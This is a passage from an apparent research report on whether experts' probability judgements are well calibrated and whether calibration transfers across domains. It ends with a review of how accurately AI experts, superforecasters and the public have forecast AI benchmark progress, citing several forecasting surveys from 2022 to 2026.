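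The experts may have become better calibrated through practice. But judging a contract's chances well also helps players win, so players who were already good at it may be more likely to become experts. Comparing experts with amateurs can't separate these two explanations. Separating them would require a study that followed the same players for years.

### Experts who remain miscalibrated

Doctors can be badly calibrated even though they make diagnoses every day and some get test results soon afterwards. In 1981 Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead reported on doctors who estimated the chance of pneumonia in 1,531 patients with a cough. Of the patients to whom the doctors gave the highest probability, about 88%, fewer than 20% had pneumonia. The doctors took account of abnormal findings but gave too little weight to normal ones.

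Koehler, Brenner and Griffin call this pattern overprediction because the probabilities are higher than the observed frequencies throughout. Their review, *The Calibration of Expert Judgment* (2012, first printed in 2002), covers experts at work in fields including medicine, law, business and sport. They examine whether mental shortcuts that psychologists found in the laboratory can explain experts' errors. One such shortcut is to judge how closely a patient resembles a typical case of a disease, without considering how rare the disease is. A doctor who does this will overestimate the chance of rare diseases no matter how many patients she sees.

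Ordinary practice may not correct a doctor who overestimates the chance of pneumonia. She orders X-rays mainly for patients she suspects of having it, so she seldom learns for certain whether the others did. She also has good reason to be cautious, because missing a case is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. That can justify an X-ray for a patient with a 10% chance of pneumonia, but it doesn't justify estimating that chance at 88%.

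Doctors' estimates can also be inconsistent. Mellers and colleagues describe an experiment in which 27 general practitioners estimated the chance of heart failure in 45 written cases, five of which appeared twice. In 13% of the repeated cases, the doctor's two estimates differed by more than 20 percentage points. As explained earlier, random variation like this can make an expert look overconfident even if her judgements are right on average.

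Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or wishful*, asked 481 American lawyers to name the minimum result they hoped to achieve in a case set for trial and to estimate their chance of achieving it. Judged against the eventual outcomes, the lawyers were overconfident overall, and those with more years of experience were no better calibrated. This suggests that handling cases is not enough to teach calibration.

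Findings on calibration in business and sport vary by task. Mellers and colleagues cite research showing that financial investors are prone to overconfidence and that investment managers in the US and Taiwan made inaccurate predictions, although inaccuracy doesn't by itself prove miscalibration. They list racetrack bookmakers among well-calibrated professionals. Bookmakers see the result of a race within minutes and lose money when they misjudge the horses' chances.

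In the best-known study of political experts, published in 2005, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 of them. The project ran for almost 20 years, according to *Expert Political judgment*, Collins's commentary on Tetlock's book. Participants rated the likelihood of three possible outcomes from 0 to 10. The outcomes might be that a country's economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or higher.

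About 15% of the outcomes that the experts called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they called certain did not. Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own field than well-informed experts from other fields. When a forecast failed, many experts argued that they had been nearly right, or wrong only about the timing, which can keep them from learning from the outcome.

Tetlock also found that experts who drew on many ideas and readily changed their minds were better calibrated than those who explained most events with one big theory. This suggests that calibration depends on how a person thinks, as the rival hypothesis holds, and not only on experience with a particular kind of question.

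### How repeated judgement could improve calibration

Suppose an expert says 80% for events that happen 65% of the time. To discover her error, she needs a series of cases similar enough that lessons from one apply to the next. She must learn what happened in each case while she still remembers her reasoning, and the outcome must be clear enough that no one can dispute it. She also needs to know what probability she gave. If she remembers only that she "thought it was likely", she can't tell whether 80% was too high. People who know how something turned out also tend to exaggerate how strongly they expected it.

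Finally, she needs a reason to correct the error. If her clients prefer a confident adviser, she may notice that she is wrong too often and still say 80%.

Even under good conditions, learning takes many cases. If an expert's 80% forecasts come true only 65% of the time, ten of them will typically produce six or seven successes instead of eight, which could easily be bad luck. After 100, she will have about 65 successes instead of 80, which is very unlikely to be luck. A weather forecaster who makes 15 rain forecasts a week, a tenth of them at 80%, will make 100 forecasts at 80% in about 15 months. A lawyer with 20 trials a year and the same share of 80% forecasts would need 50 years. She could detect general overconfidence in about five years by pooling her forecasts at all probabilities, but only if she had written them down.

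The St. Louis experiment gives some support for the importance of feedback, because the same forecasters did well on the question whose answers they normally saw and badly on the other one. It is less clear that stating a probability matters. Krawczyk and Wilamowski note that bridge players rarely make explicit forecasts during play, yet Keren's experts were well calibrated when he asked for them. Bridge scoring may serve the same purpose as explicit forecasts. It usually rewards players for bidding a contract only if the contract is likely enough to succeed, so every auction tests their judgement of the odds.

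There is little direct evidence that rewards improve calibration. Paying the Warsaw players for accuracy had no effect, but rewards could still work slowly, by encouraging people to practise or by driving poor judges out of the profession.

Weather forecasters had another advantage because, as Murphy and Winkler mention, the Weather Service routinely gave them probabilities generated from computer models as guidance. Some of their good calibration may therefore have come from these tools rather than from personal experience.

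### When to trust an expert

The psychologist James Shanteau argued in 1992 that experts' performance depends heavily on the task. Experts tend to do better when they judge things rather than human behaviour, when the problem is repetitive and fairly predictable, and when they have feedback and decision aids. Shanteau listed weather forecasters among the professions with good performance and clinical psychologists among those with poor performance. Doctors appeared on both lists because medicine includes tasks of both kinds.

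In a 2009 paper, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, proposed two conditions for it to be reliable. The environment must contain regular patterns that help predict events, and the expert must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Poker meets the first condition even though it involves a great deal of luck, because its odds are stable.

These conditions are for good judgement in general, and calibration may require less. Experts need regular patterns to tell which events are more likely than others, but to be calibrated they mostly need a way to find out how often they are wrong. Many of Tetlock's experts faced very unpredictable events, but they could have been better calibrated by staying close to the base rate instead of calling so many outcomes impossible or certain.

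The table compares the main cases.

| Experts and question | Similar cases | Feedback | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasters: rain at a point | Every shift | Within about a day | Good |
| Weather forecasters: rain anywhere in the area | Every shift | Little or none | Probabilities too low |
| Expert bridge players | Many per tournament | Within minutes | Almost perfect |
| Amateur bridge players | Many per tournament | Within minutes | Overconfident |
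| Doctors: pneumonia | Frequent | Mostly for patients they test | Probabilities far too high |
| Trial lawyers | Fewer and more varied | Often after months or years | Overconfident |
| Political experts | Varied | Often slow and open to dispute | Overconfident |
| Canadian intelligence analysts | Varied | Little formal feedback | Good, somewhat underconfident |

Most of the cases fit this pattern, but amateur bridge players remain overconfident despite excellent feedback, so favourable conditions evidently don't guarantee good calibration. Amateurs may be overconfident because they play less than experts, pay less attention to their mistakes or lack the skill to judge a hand.

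David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) examined 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found very good calibration and discrimination. Where the analysts erred, they were mostly underconfident, especially on harder questions, which is the opposite of the usual hard-easy effect. Their performance is harder to explain, because Shanteau had listed intelligence analysts among the professions with poor performance, and the Canadians had little formal feedback on their accuracy.

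The analysts attached numerical probabilities to their forecasts and had to defend their judgements to managers and sceptical readers. That may have discouraged them from expressing the certainty that Tetlock's experts could express with little consequence. The analysts also chose many of the statements in their reports, whereas Tetlock set the questions, so some of the analysts' forecasts may have been easier. Still, their record is strong evidence that people can be well calibrated without regular scoring, though it doesn't show that they would have been equally well calibrated on events that almost never happen.

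### The links in an AI-risk judgement

Of the four links in an AI-risk judgement, capability comes closest to meeting these conditions. Benchmark results for new models usually arrive within months, and the scores are fairly unambiguous. A researcher who writes down her probabilities can compare them with the results and learn from them, although her cases are less alike than a weather forecaster's because both the models and the tests keep changing.

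The St. Louis results are a reason for caution even here. A researcher may learn to predict whether a model will pass a test of hacking skill without learning to predict whether it can break into a real company. The two questions sound closely related, as did the questions about rain at one gauge and rain anywhere in the city. If she sees results only for the test, she can't find out whether she misjudges real attacks.

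Experts who judge how attackers use AI and how defences fail get incomplete feedback, much as doctors do. A security engineer learns only about the attacks that someone detects, so she could be well calibrated about the incidents she investigates and badly wrong about how many she misses. Insurers see many claims for ordinary losses, so they can learn what a typical cyberattack costs, but they get little practice at estimating the cost of an attack much larger than any in their records.

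Experts get no repeated feedback on their forecasts of an AI catastrophe. Smaller incidents happen more often, but an expert who learns to predict them is practising on a different question. Experts would also learn little from a long period without a catastrophe. If three experts put the yearly chance of one at 0.1%, 1% and 3%, and the risk stayed constant, the chance of 30 years without a catastrophe would be about 97% on the first estimate, 74% on the second and 40% on the third, so such a record would not rule out any of them.

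## Does calibration carry over from one domain to another?

People who learn to be less overconfident on one kind of question often become somewhat less overconfident on others, but the improvement shrinks when the task changes and sometimes disappears. The experiments are few and mostly small. They are also narrower than the claim about experts, because most gave people brief training and then changed the task, whereas an expert on AI risk may have spent years learning to judge one kind of question.

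### Training on one task, testing on another

In *Realism of confidence judgments*, Adams and Adams (1961) called calibration "realism" and wanted a measure of it that would work for tasks as different as perception, movement and recall. They used the average gap, ignoring its direction, between the probabilities a person states and the share of answers that are right. If half of someone's probabilities are 20 points too high and the other half are exactly right, the score is 10 points. Lichtenstein and colleagues point out that measures of this kind don't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Training that turned people from 10 points overconfident to 10 points underconfident would seem to have had no effect.

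Adams and Adams trained people on a series of tasks and tested them on a separate one. According to the summary by Babadimas, Boras and colleagues in *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains* (2019), calibration also improved on the untrained task, but by less than on the trained ones. The variety of the training may have helped. Research on analogies suggests that people are better at recognising a structure in a new problem if they have met several problems that share it, rather than only one.

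Much longer training gave more mixed results. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people make 200 probability judgements in each of 11 sessions, with detailed feedback after every session. Participants improved a good deal, but almost entirely after the first round of feedback. The training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A second experiment with only three sessions produced the same pattern.

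People improved after one round of feedback. That is too little to teach anyone much about a subject, so they probably learned that they say "90%" too often. A rule like "be less sure" should be easy to apply elsewhere, so it is surprising that the feedback had no effect on two of the tasks. Babadimas and colleagues attribute this to people not seeing the connection between the old task and the new one. Or the two tasks may have needed a different correction. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff left the question open.

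In 1999 Bornstein and Zickafoose tested whether training on general-knowledge questions carries over to eyewitness memory. The training reduced people's overconfidence about what they had witnessed, but it did not improve their calibration or discrimination.

Overconfidence can disappear while calibration gets worse, because such studies usually measure overconfidence as average confidence minus the share of correct answers, and an average can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a witness is 90% sure of half her answers and 70% sure of the rest, and gets 70% right in both halves. On average she is 10 points overconfident. If she learns to say 50% instead of 70% for the second half, her average confidence falls to 70%, which matches her accuracy, but her confidence is now off by 20 points in both halves instead of one. General advice to be less confident can have this effect, because people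 don't learn from it which answers to doubt.

### From general knowledge to petroleum engineering

Babadimas and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the question about experts, testing 54 current and recent students at a petroleum engineering school in Adelaide. For each question, the students gave a range that they were 80% sure contained the answer. They first answered 30 general-knowledge questions, such as how many countries the Nile crosses. The researchers then divided them into two groups with similar scores and sent one group a training document. It contained each student's calibration curve, a plot of the student's ranges against the true answers, and advice on how to do better, including by giving wider ranges. Both groups then answered 20 more general-knowledge questions and 20 on petroleum engineering, such as how much stiffer a hard sandstone is than coal.

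Before the training, 42% of true values fell inside the trained group's ranges. Afterwards the figure was 59% on general knowledge but only 50% on petroleum engineering. For the untrained students, it was about 50% on all three tests. So the training improved calibration on general knowledge, the subject it covered, but even there the students remained far from 80%.

It is unclear whether any of the improvement carried over to petroleum. The trained students scored 8 points higher on the petroleum test than on their own first test, about half of their 17-point gain on general knowledge. But they did no better on the petroleum test than the untrained students. The two comparisons give different results because the trained group had started slightly behind. If that early gap reflected a real difference between the groups, the trained students caught up, and some of the training did transfer.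 If the gap was luck, the groups were equally good to begin with, and their equal petroleum scores show no sign of transfer.

A direct test would compare how much each group's score changed between the first test and the petroleum test. The separate comparisons that the researchers report don't settle the question. The comparison with the untrained group is safer, because both groups answered the same petroleum questions, while a comparison of one group's scores on two tests also depends on which questions were on each. If hit rates typically vary by 20 percentage points from one question to another, the choice of questions alone would produce a difference of about 6 points between tests of 30 and 20 questions, which isn't much smaller than an 8-point gain.

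The study has other weaknesses. It was an undergraduate project with only 25 trained and 29 untrained students. The researchers moved two students from the trained group to the untrained group because they failed a short quiz on the training document, which they probably hadn't read carefully. In the untrained group, 72% had already been taught something about calibration, compared with 40% of the trained group. The petroleum questions also had to be simple enough for students in every year, so they tested familiarity with the subject more than expertise.

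Babadimas and colleagues conclude only that any transfer was well below 100%. They suspect that students didn't realise the advice about trivia also applied to petroleum. One could test this by telling some students to use the training on the petroleum questions. If this raised their scores, they were able to transfer the skill but needed to be told to.

### Wider ranges but no better guesses

A smaller experiment gives a clearer picture of what may carry over. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Expert Judgment*, Goldenson and Stoddard (2013) trained software engineers to give 90% ranges for facts about real software projects, such as how many lines of code they contained or how many years of labour they took. Seven of the 14 people in the first group had practised on general-knowledge questions the day before.

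Those seven gave wider ranges on the software questions, and their ranges contained the true answer more often on all three tests. But their best guesses (the midpoints of their ranges) were no closer to the truth. The trivia practice seems to have taught them to admit more uncertainty without helping them estimate the size of a software project.

With seven people in each group, only one of the three differences in hit rate was statistically significant, and the advantage had narrowed by the third test. Attendance was voluntary, so the people who came on both days may have been more motivated. One of the seven wrote that they had gone back to their "bad habits" on the first software test before widening their ranges on the next two. That fits the idea that people can apply the training to a new subject but don't always think to do so right away.

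Losing feedback can also make a sensible person look miscalibrated in a new field. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, worked out when people with coherent probabilities should expect to be calibrated. They should always expect to be if they learn each outcome before making the next judgement. If they get no feedback and regard the events as interchangeable, they should expect to be calibrated only if they also regard the events as independent. Otherwise a single surprise that affects many of the events can make most of their forecasts wrong at once, as with the correlated test questions described earlier.

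An expert working in her own field may see results as she goes, while researchers who test her outside it usually give her all the questions at once. Some apparent failures of transfer may therefore come from the loss of feedback. Kadane and Lichtenstein don't think this accounts for the widespread overconfidence psychologists have found, although they doubt that training people to be calibrated is worth the effort.

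### Does knowing a subject help?

Experts usually start with knowledge of a subject rather than the kind of training given in these experiments. The untrained petroleum students knew more about petroleum than most people, but they were just as overconfident about it as about general knowledge.

Craig McKenzie, Michael Liersch and Ilan Yaniv found much the same in 2008 with a better design. They asked IT professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego, for 90% ranges on questions about both the IT industry and the university. Each group was expert on one subject and inexperienced on the other, so differences in the difficulty of the questions couldn't be mistaken for an effect of expertise. The experts' ranges were centred closer to the true values, which made them more likely to contain the answer, but they were also narrower, which cancelled out that advantage. Experts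 and novices were about equally overconfident. In a second experiment, both groups wrongly expected the experts to be much less overconfident.

The IT professionals were no better calibrated in their own field than outside it. This is evidence against the simplest version of the claim that calibration stays within a domain, in which experts are well calibrated in their own field and badly calibrated elsewhere. But people can be familiar with a subject without regularly giving ranges and checking them, so we can't tell from this study how people who get regular feedback would have done. The weather forecasters in St. Louis had such feedback, and their good calibration didn't extend even to a closely related question about rain.

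Knowledge may also make it harder for people to tell which of their judgements to trust. In 1987 Arthur Glenberg and William Epstein had students with varying amounts of coursework in physics or music theory read 16 short texts, some on each subject. The students rated how confident they were that they could judge inferences from each text, then took a test. Within a subject, students with more expertise were worse at telling which texts they had understood, but across the two subjects, students' confidence matched their performance well.

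Glenberg and Epstein called the link between confidence and performance "calibration of comprehension". This measure is closer to discrimination, because a student could score well on it and still be far too confident about every text.

Their explanation is that students judged themselves instead of the text. A physics student thinks "I know physics" and rates all the physics texts high and all the music texts low. Her ratings correctly predict that she will do better on physics, but they don't help her notice a physics text she has misunderstood. If professionals do the same, an expert's confidence is a fair guide to which field she knows best but a poor one to which of her claims within that field are right.

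### The case for a general skill

If calibration is partly a general trait, as the rival hypothesis holds, people who are overconfident on one task should tend to be overconfident on others.

The evidence that calibration carries over from one domain to another is inconsistent. In 1999 Joshua Klayman and colleagues found correlations of around 0.5 between people's tendencies to overestimate their scores on different quizzes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In 1997 Richard West and Keith Stanovich compared a general-knowledge test with a game of sliding pennies into a target zone, and found correlations between 0.07 and 0.24. Bornstein and Zickafoose found a correlation of about 0.3 between general-knowledge and eyewitness tests. The correlation generally seems weaker when the tasks are less alike.

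In 2023 researchers gave 381 American baseball fans three very different tasks of ten questions each. The fans predicted the winners of baseball games, solved visual puzzles and guessed people's weights from photographs, then estimated their own scores. The correlation between how much they overestimated themselves on one task and on another averaged only 0.12. When 138 of the fans repeated the tasks ten months later, the average was 0.15. A separate group of 135 football fans predicted games twice, a week apart, and the correlation between their overestimation the first time and the second was 0.29. Standard personality tests give correlations above 0.9 over a similar interval.

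These correlations probably understate how consistent people are, because ten questions give a very noisy measure. The baseball predictions were no better than coin tosses on average, and luck alone would account for about half of the differences between fans in how far they overestimated their scores. Even so, the results don't suggest that people are consistent enough for an official to infer much about an expert's calibration in a field where nobody has tested her.

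One measure did appear very stable. The baseball fans also estimated how everyone else's scores were spread out, and how certain they were in these estimates correlated at 0.68 between tasks. But the researchers calculated overconfidence for this measure by comparing every fan's estimated spread with the same true spread, so the correlation shows only that fans who drew a wide spread on one task tended to draw a wide spread on the next. This is evidence of a consistent habit in expressing uncertainty, but the habit may not suit every task.

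This distinction between confidence and calibration weakens the case that calibration is a general trait. As with the hard-easy effect, someone whose confidence stays the same while her accuracy varies can be well calibrated in one field and overconfident in another. To stay calibrated across fields, people have to notice how much less they know in some fields and lower their confidence accordingly.

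Superforecasters are the best evidence that some people can carry calibration from one domain to another. Mellers and colleagues describe a group that included lawyers, pharmacists, photographers and computer scientists. The tournament questions covered so many subjects that nobody could be an expert in all of them. Superforecasters still did well, and in one comparison they were about 30% more accurate, by Brier score, than US intelligence analysts who answered the same questions.

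Mellers and colleagues tested whether this skill extended beyond forecasting by giving two surveys to superforecasters, less accurate forecasters and undergraduates. The first survey included 173 superforecasters and the second 67. In one task, participants estimated the probability that an intelligence report meant by a phrase such as "likely". A consistent person should give "likely" the same meaning whether the event is a Chinese seizure of a disputed reef or a North Korean missile launch. Other tasks were probability puzzles, such as choosing the medical test that would best distinguish between two diseases. Superforecasters did at least as well as the other groups on every quality the researchers measured.

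That supports the idea that good judgement has a general component, but none of these tasks measured calibration. What the researchers called discrimination was how far apart people placed "almost certain" and "almost impossible". The comparison groups also differed from the superforecasters in more than forecasting skill. The undergraduates were much younger, and the less accurate forecasters had received no training in probability and had worked alone, while superforecasters worked in teams.

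The tournaments are stronger evidence, but their questions were similar in form even when their subjects differed. They all asked for probabilities of events with clear deadlines, the answers usually came soon, and forecasters could look up the background. Superforecasters had also practised on this kind of mixed collection. They may have learned a method that works for these questions, such as starting from the base rate and adjusting for the case at hand. That method would be harder to use where there are few similar events.

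### Experts outside their field

Expertise could make people worse judges outside their field if they don't notice how much less they know there, because it gives them confidence they haven't earned. In a 2019 paper, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne introduced the term "epistemic trespassing" for passing judgement in a field where one's expertise doesn't provide the necessary competence. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and later claimed large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers tested the idea and rejected it.

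Ballantyne notes that many important questions belong to more than one field, so experts often can't avoid trespassing on another field. He considers the defence that a trespasser's skills carry over, but thinks trespassers need good reason to believe this. The training experiments suggest that he is right to ask for evidence. Trespassers are also badly placed to judge whether their skills carry over, because they may lack the knowledge to notice their mistakes.

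Pauling is only one case, however, and people remember the experts who spoke about another field and were wrong. A collection of such cases can't show how often experts are overconfident outside their own fields, or whether they are more overconfident there than within them.

In 2015 Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning studied "overclaiming" by asking people how familiar they were with terms, some of which the researchers had invented. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about personal finance were more likely to claim that they knew invented financial terms, even after the researchers controlled for actual knowledge. In another experiment, an easy geography quiz made people feel more expert about geography, and they then claimed to know more places that didn't exist.

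The participants were mostly members of the public, and they overclaimed in subjects they thought they knew, so the experiments don't show that professionals overclaim in other people's fields. But they do suggest how that might happen. Feeling knowledgeable can itself make people think they recognise things they have never encountered, so an expert who sees a new subject as an extension of her own may be just as confident about it. A machine-learning researcher is more at risk of this if she thinks of an AI-assisted epidemic as a question about AI rather than about viruses. The physics students made a similar mistake when they judged a text by its subject.

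### Habits transfer better than knowledge

The evidence suggests that calibration carries over only partly from one domain to another. Adams and Adams found improvement on an untrained task, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found some on several tasks, and the software engineers gave wider ranges after practising on trivia. But whenever researchers compared the new task with the old one, the improvement on the new task was smaller or absent.

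The most plausible reading of the evidence is that people carry habits of expressing uncertainty from one domain to another, at least when they remember to use them, but not the knowledge needed to apply them correctly. This would explain why the software engineers' ranges improved but their best guesses didn't, and why Bornstein and Zickafoose's participants became less overconfident without becoming better calibrated. Both findings come from small or indirect tests, so this reading has not been established.

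A habit of correcting for overconfidence can carry over fully to a new field and still only partly fix the problem there. Suppose an engineer has learned that her instinctive 90% ranges are half as wide as they should be, so she always doubles them. If her errors follow a bell curve, doubling raises her hit rate in her own field from about 59% to 90%. In another field, where her instinctive ranges are only a quarter of the right width, doubling raises her hit rate from about 32% to 59%, which leaves her still badly overconfident. In a third field, where her instinctive ranges were already right, doubling would make them twice as wide as they should be.

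The same problem could affect judgements about rare disasters. People who practise on questions whose answers are often "yes" may learn to avoid probabilities near zero, which works well for most elections and product launches. But if they therefore give a 5% chance to an event whose true chance is 0.1%, they overstate the danger fifty-fold. A good record on ordinary questions is some reason to expect that an expert won't claim certainty about AI risk without grounds. It is much weaker evidence that she can tell a 5% risk from a 0.1% risk, because that requires knowledge of the risk itself.

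## How accurate have AI experts been about AI capabilities?

AI experts have usually underestimated the pace of AI progress, although superforecasters and the public have tended to be further off. Some one-year forecasts by people who follow AI closely were about right. But few of these forecasts have known outcomes, and most concern closely related questions, so the record is much better evidence of the direction of the errors than of how well calibrated anyone is.

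For years, the main evidence came from surveys that asked AI researchers about distant events. In a survey by AI Impacts, a research group, the median expert expected AI to exceed human performance in 2061, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes a later survey, from 2023, in which researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. That date was 13 years earlier than the one from a similar survey the year before. ChatGPT came out between those two surveys, and such a large shift suggests that recent progress had surprised many researchers, but it doesn't show which forecast is closer to the truth. None of these forecasts can be scored yet, so testing accuracy requires questions with earlier deadlines.

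### Forecasts made in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, included many such questions. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. In announcing the accuracy results, the institute counted 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. An older series of forum posts, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, reverses these two numbers, probably by mistake.

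Participants first made forecasts alone. Experts then discussed theirs with other experts, and superforecasters with other superforecasters. Finally, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the participants debated again and submitted new forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) mentions prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, payable after those dates. The organisers also encouraged participants to write explanations that would make other people's forecasts more accurate. Even so, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side changed its forecasts much over four months of discussion.

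By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Four of those 38 concerned well-known tests of AI, and progress on all four was faster than either group had thought likely. The table shows the probability that each group had given to the actual results.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
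| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave these outcomes two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The experts may have done better partly because they followed AI news more closely. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of benchmark scores through Hypermind, a forecasting platform. The forecasters expected the best score on the MATH benchmark in mid-2022 to be 12.7%, but it was 50.3%. One language model, Minerva, had raised the record from 7% to 50%.

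Steinhardt (2023) points out in *AI forecasting two years in* that the tournament's superforecasters failed to anticipate Minerva. They initially gave only a 5% chance to a MATH score above 55%, a threshold just above Minerva's score that summer. The AI experts may have looked better at that stage only because they had heard about Minerva in time. The superforecasters later raised their forecasts.

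In July 2022 Steinhardt also forecast the best MATH and MMLU scores by the end of June 2023 himself. The results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his ranges, and the crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters did worst, because the true MMLU score was far outside their range. Steinhardt ranked the tournament's AI experts below himself and Metaculus but above the tournament's superforecasters. He judged both tournament groups against a newer Metaculus forecast, because neither group had made forecasts for 2023.

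*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) infers from Steinhardt's experiment that machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration by its second year. That conclusion is too strong, because Steinhardt relied on informal conversations with experts for the first year and on formal forecasts from a different group for the second.

Over all 38 questions, the experts' advantage disappeared. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which chance could easily explain. If accuracy follows a bell curve, that is roughly the difference between an average forecaster and one at the 57th percentile. Educated members of the public did far worse, at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants.

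This matters for the hypothesis that experts are well calibrated only in their own domain, because they also answered questions outside it. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, an analysis of the tournament's AI forecasts, distinguishes domain experts from non-domain experts and people who study existential risk in general. If the accuracy comparison covered the same groups, experts did at most slightly worse outside their field than inside it. That would be only weak evidence against a large advantage for specialists, because 38 questions leave few for each field. Accuracy scores also combine calibration with discrimination, so experts could be better calibrated in their own field without scoring noticeably better.

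Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Even the groups' median forecasts, which were more accurate than those of individuals, did not beat the trend rule. This is partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and predicting more of the same works well for both. But the no-change rule would have done very badly on MATH.

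On the climate questions, participants made the opposite mistake and expected too much progress. Experts forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters forecast $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while experts had forecast 600,000 and superforecasters 320,000.

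So the participants did not generally underestimate technological progress. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better results on AI may therefore reflect specialists' optimism about their own subject as well as their knowledge of it.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

One-year forecasts have been more accurate. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, surveyed 421 people around the start of 2025. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, most came through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. About 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Most were well-informed enthusiasts or junior professionals, and their views were closer to those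 of the AI safety community than to those of AI researchers in general.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Value in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
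| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. But forecasting FrontierMath was easier than the table suggests, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to 24% while the survey was open. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 275 of the 413 people on the survey's leaderboard made their predictions after that. The RE-Bench match may be partly luck, because the final score came from one model on five of the test's seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks other recent models might have scored higher.

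The OSWorld forecast was off by nearly 13 points, a larger error than on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI had described the forecast as fairly close, but that was based on a final score of 66.3%, which was later corrected to 72.6%. On Cybench, the median forecast was 20 points too low. Some respondents had not extended the existing trend, and many thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny.

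The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. The survey's starting figure was partly out of date, since the companies' annualised revenue had already reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. But a forecast that revenue would triple from that figure, to $19.2 billion, would still have been too low, because revenue grew 4.8-fold.

Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its own models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the level for cybersecurity would rise from low to medium, and 65% for model autonomy. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, the median chance of a rise from medium to high was 30%. All three levels rose. Epoch AI thinks respondents underestimated how much language models could help non-experts create CBRN weapons. But respondents also had to predict how OpenAI would apply its own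 criteria, so a wrong forecast wasn't necessarily a mistake about capabilities.

People who forecast AI for a living may have done better. The AI Futures Project publishes forecasts of advanced AI, and three of its staff came 10th, 16th and 41st of the 413. They did particularly well on Cybench, but two had their worst results on RE-Bench and the third on SWE-bench Verified, in each case because they expected too much progress. The comparison includes only staff who agreed to share their names, so it may leave out less successful colleagues. A colleague of theirs also chose the scoring method and decided how the questions resolved.

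The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) should eventually provide a much better record. The Forecasting Research Institute launched it in November 2025 with 339 experts. It surveys them about once a month and asks superforecasters and members of the public the same questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's aim as mapping what experts and the public believe about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects, and why. The panel defines "expert" broadly. Of the 277 experts who responded in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, and the other 157 were economists or staff at policy think tanks.

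Most of the panel's forecasts are for dates still to come, but early results suggest that its members also guessed low. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes this as a sign that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

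That may be right, but this result is weak evidence for it. The score came from only 15 problems, as a commenter on the institute's post pointed out. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the forecast of 14% amounts to about two. A model with a 20% chance of solving each problem independently would solve five or more about one time in six. However, the forecast was for the best score by any model, so an expert should have allowed for the chance that one of many attempts would be lucky.

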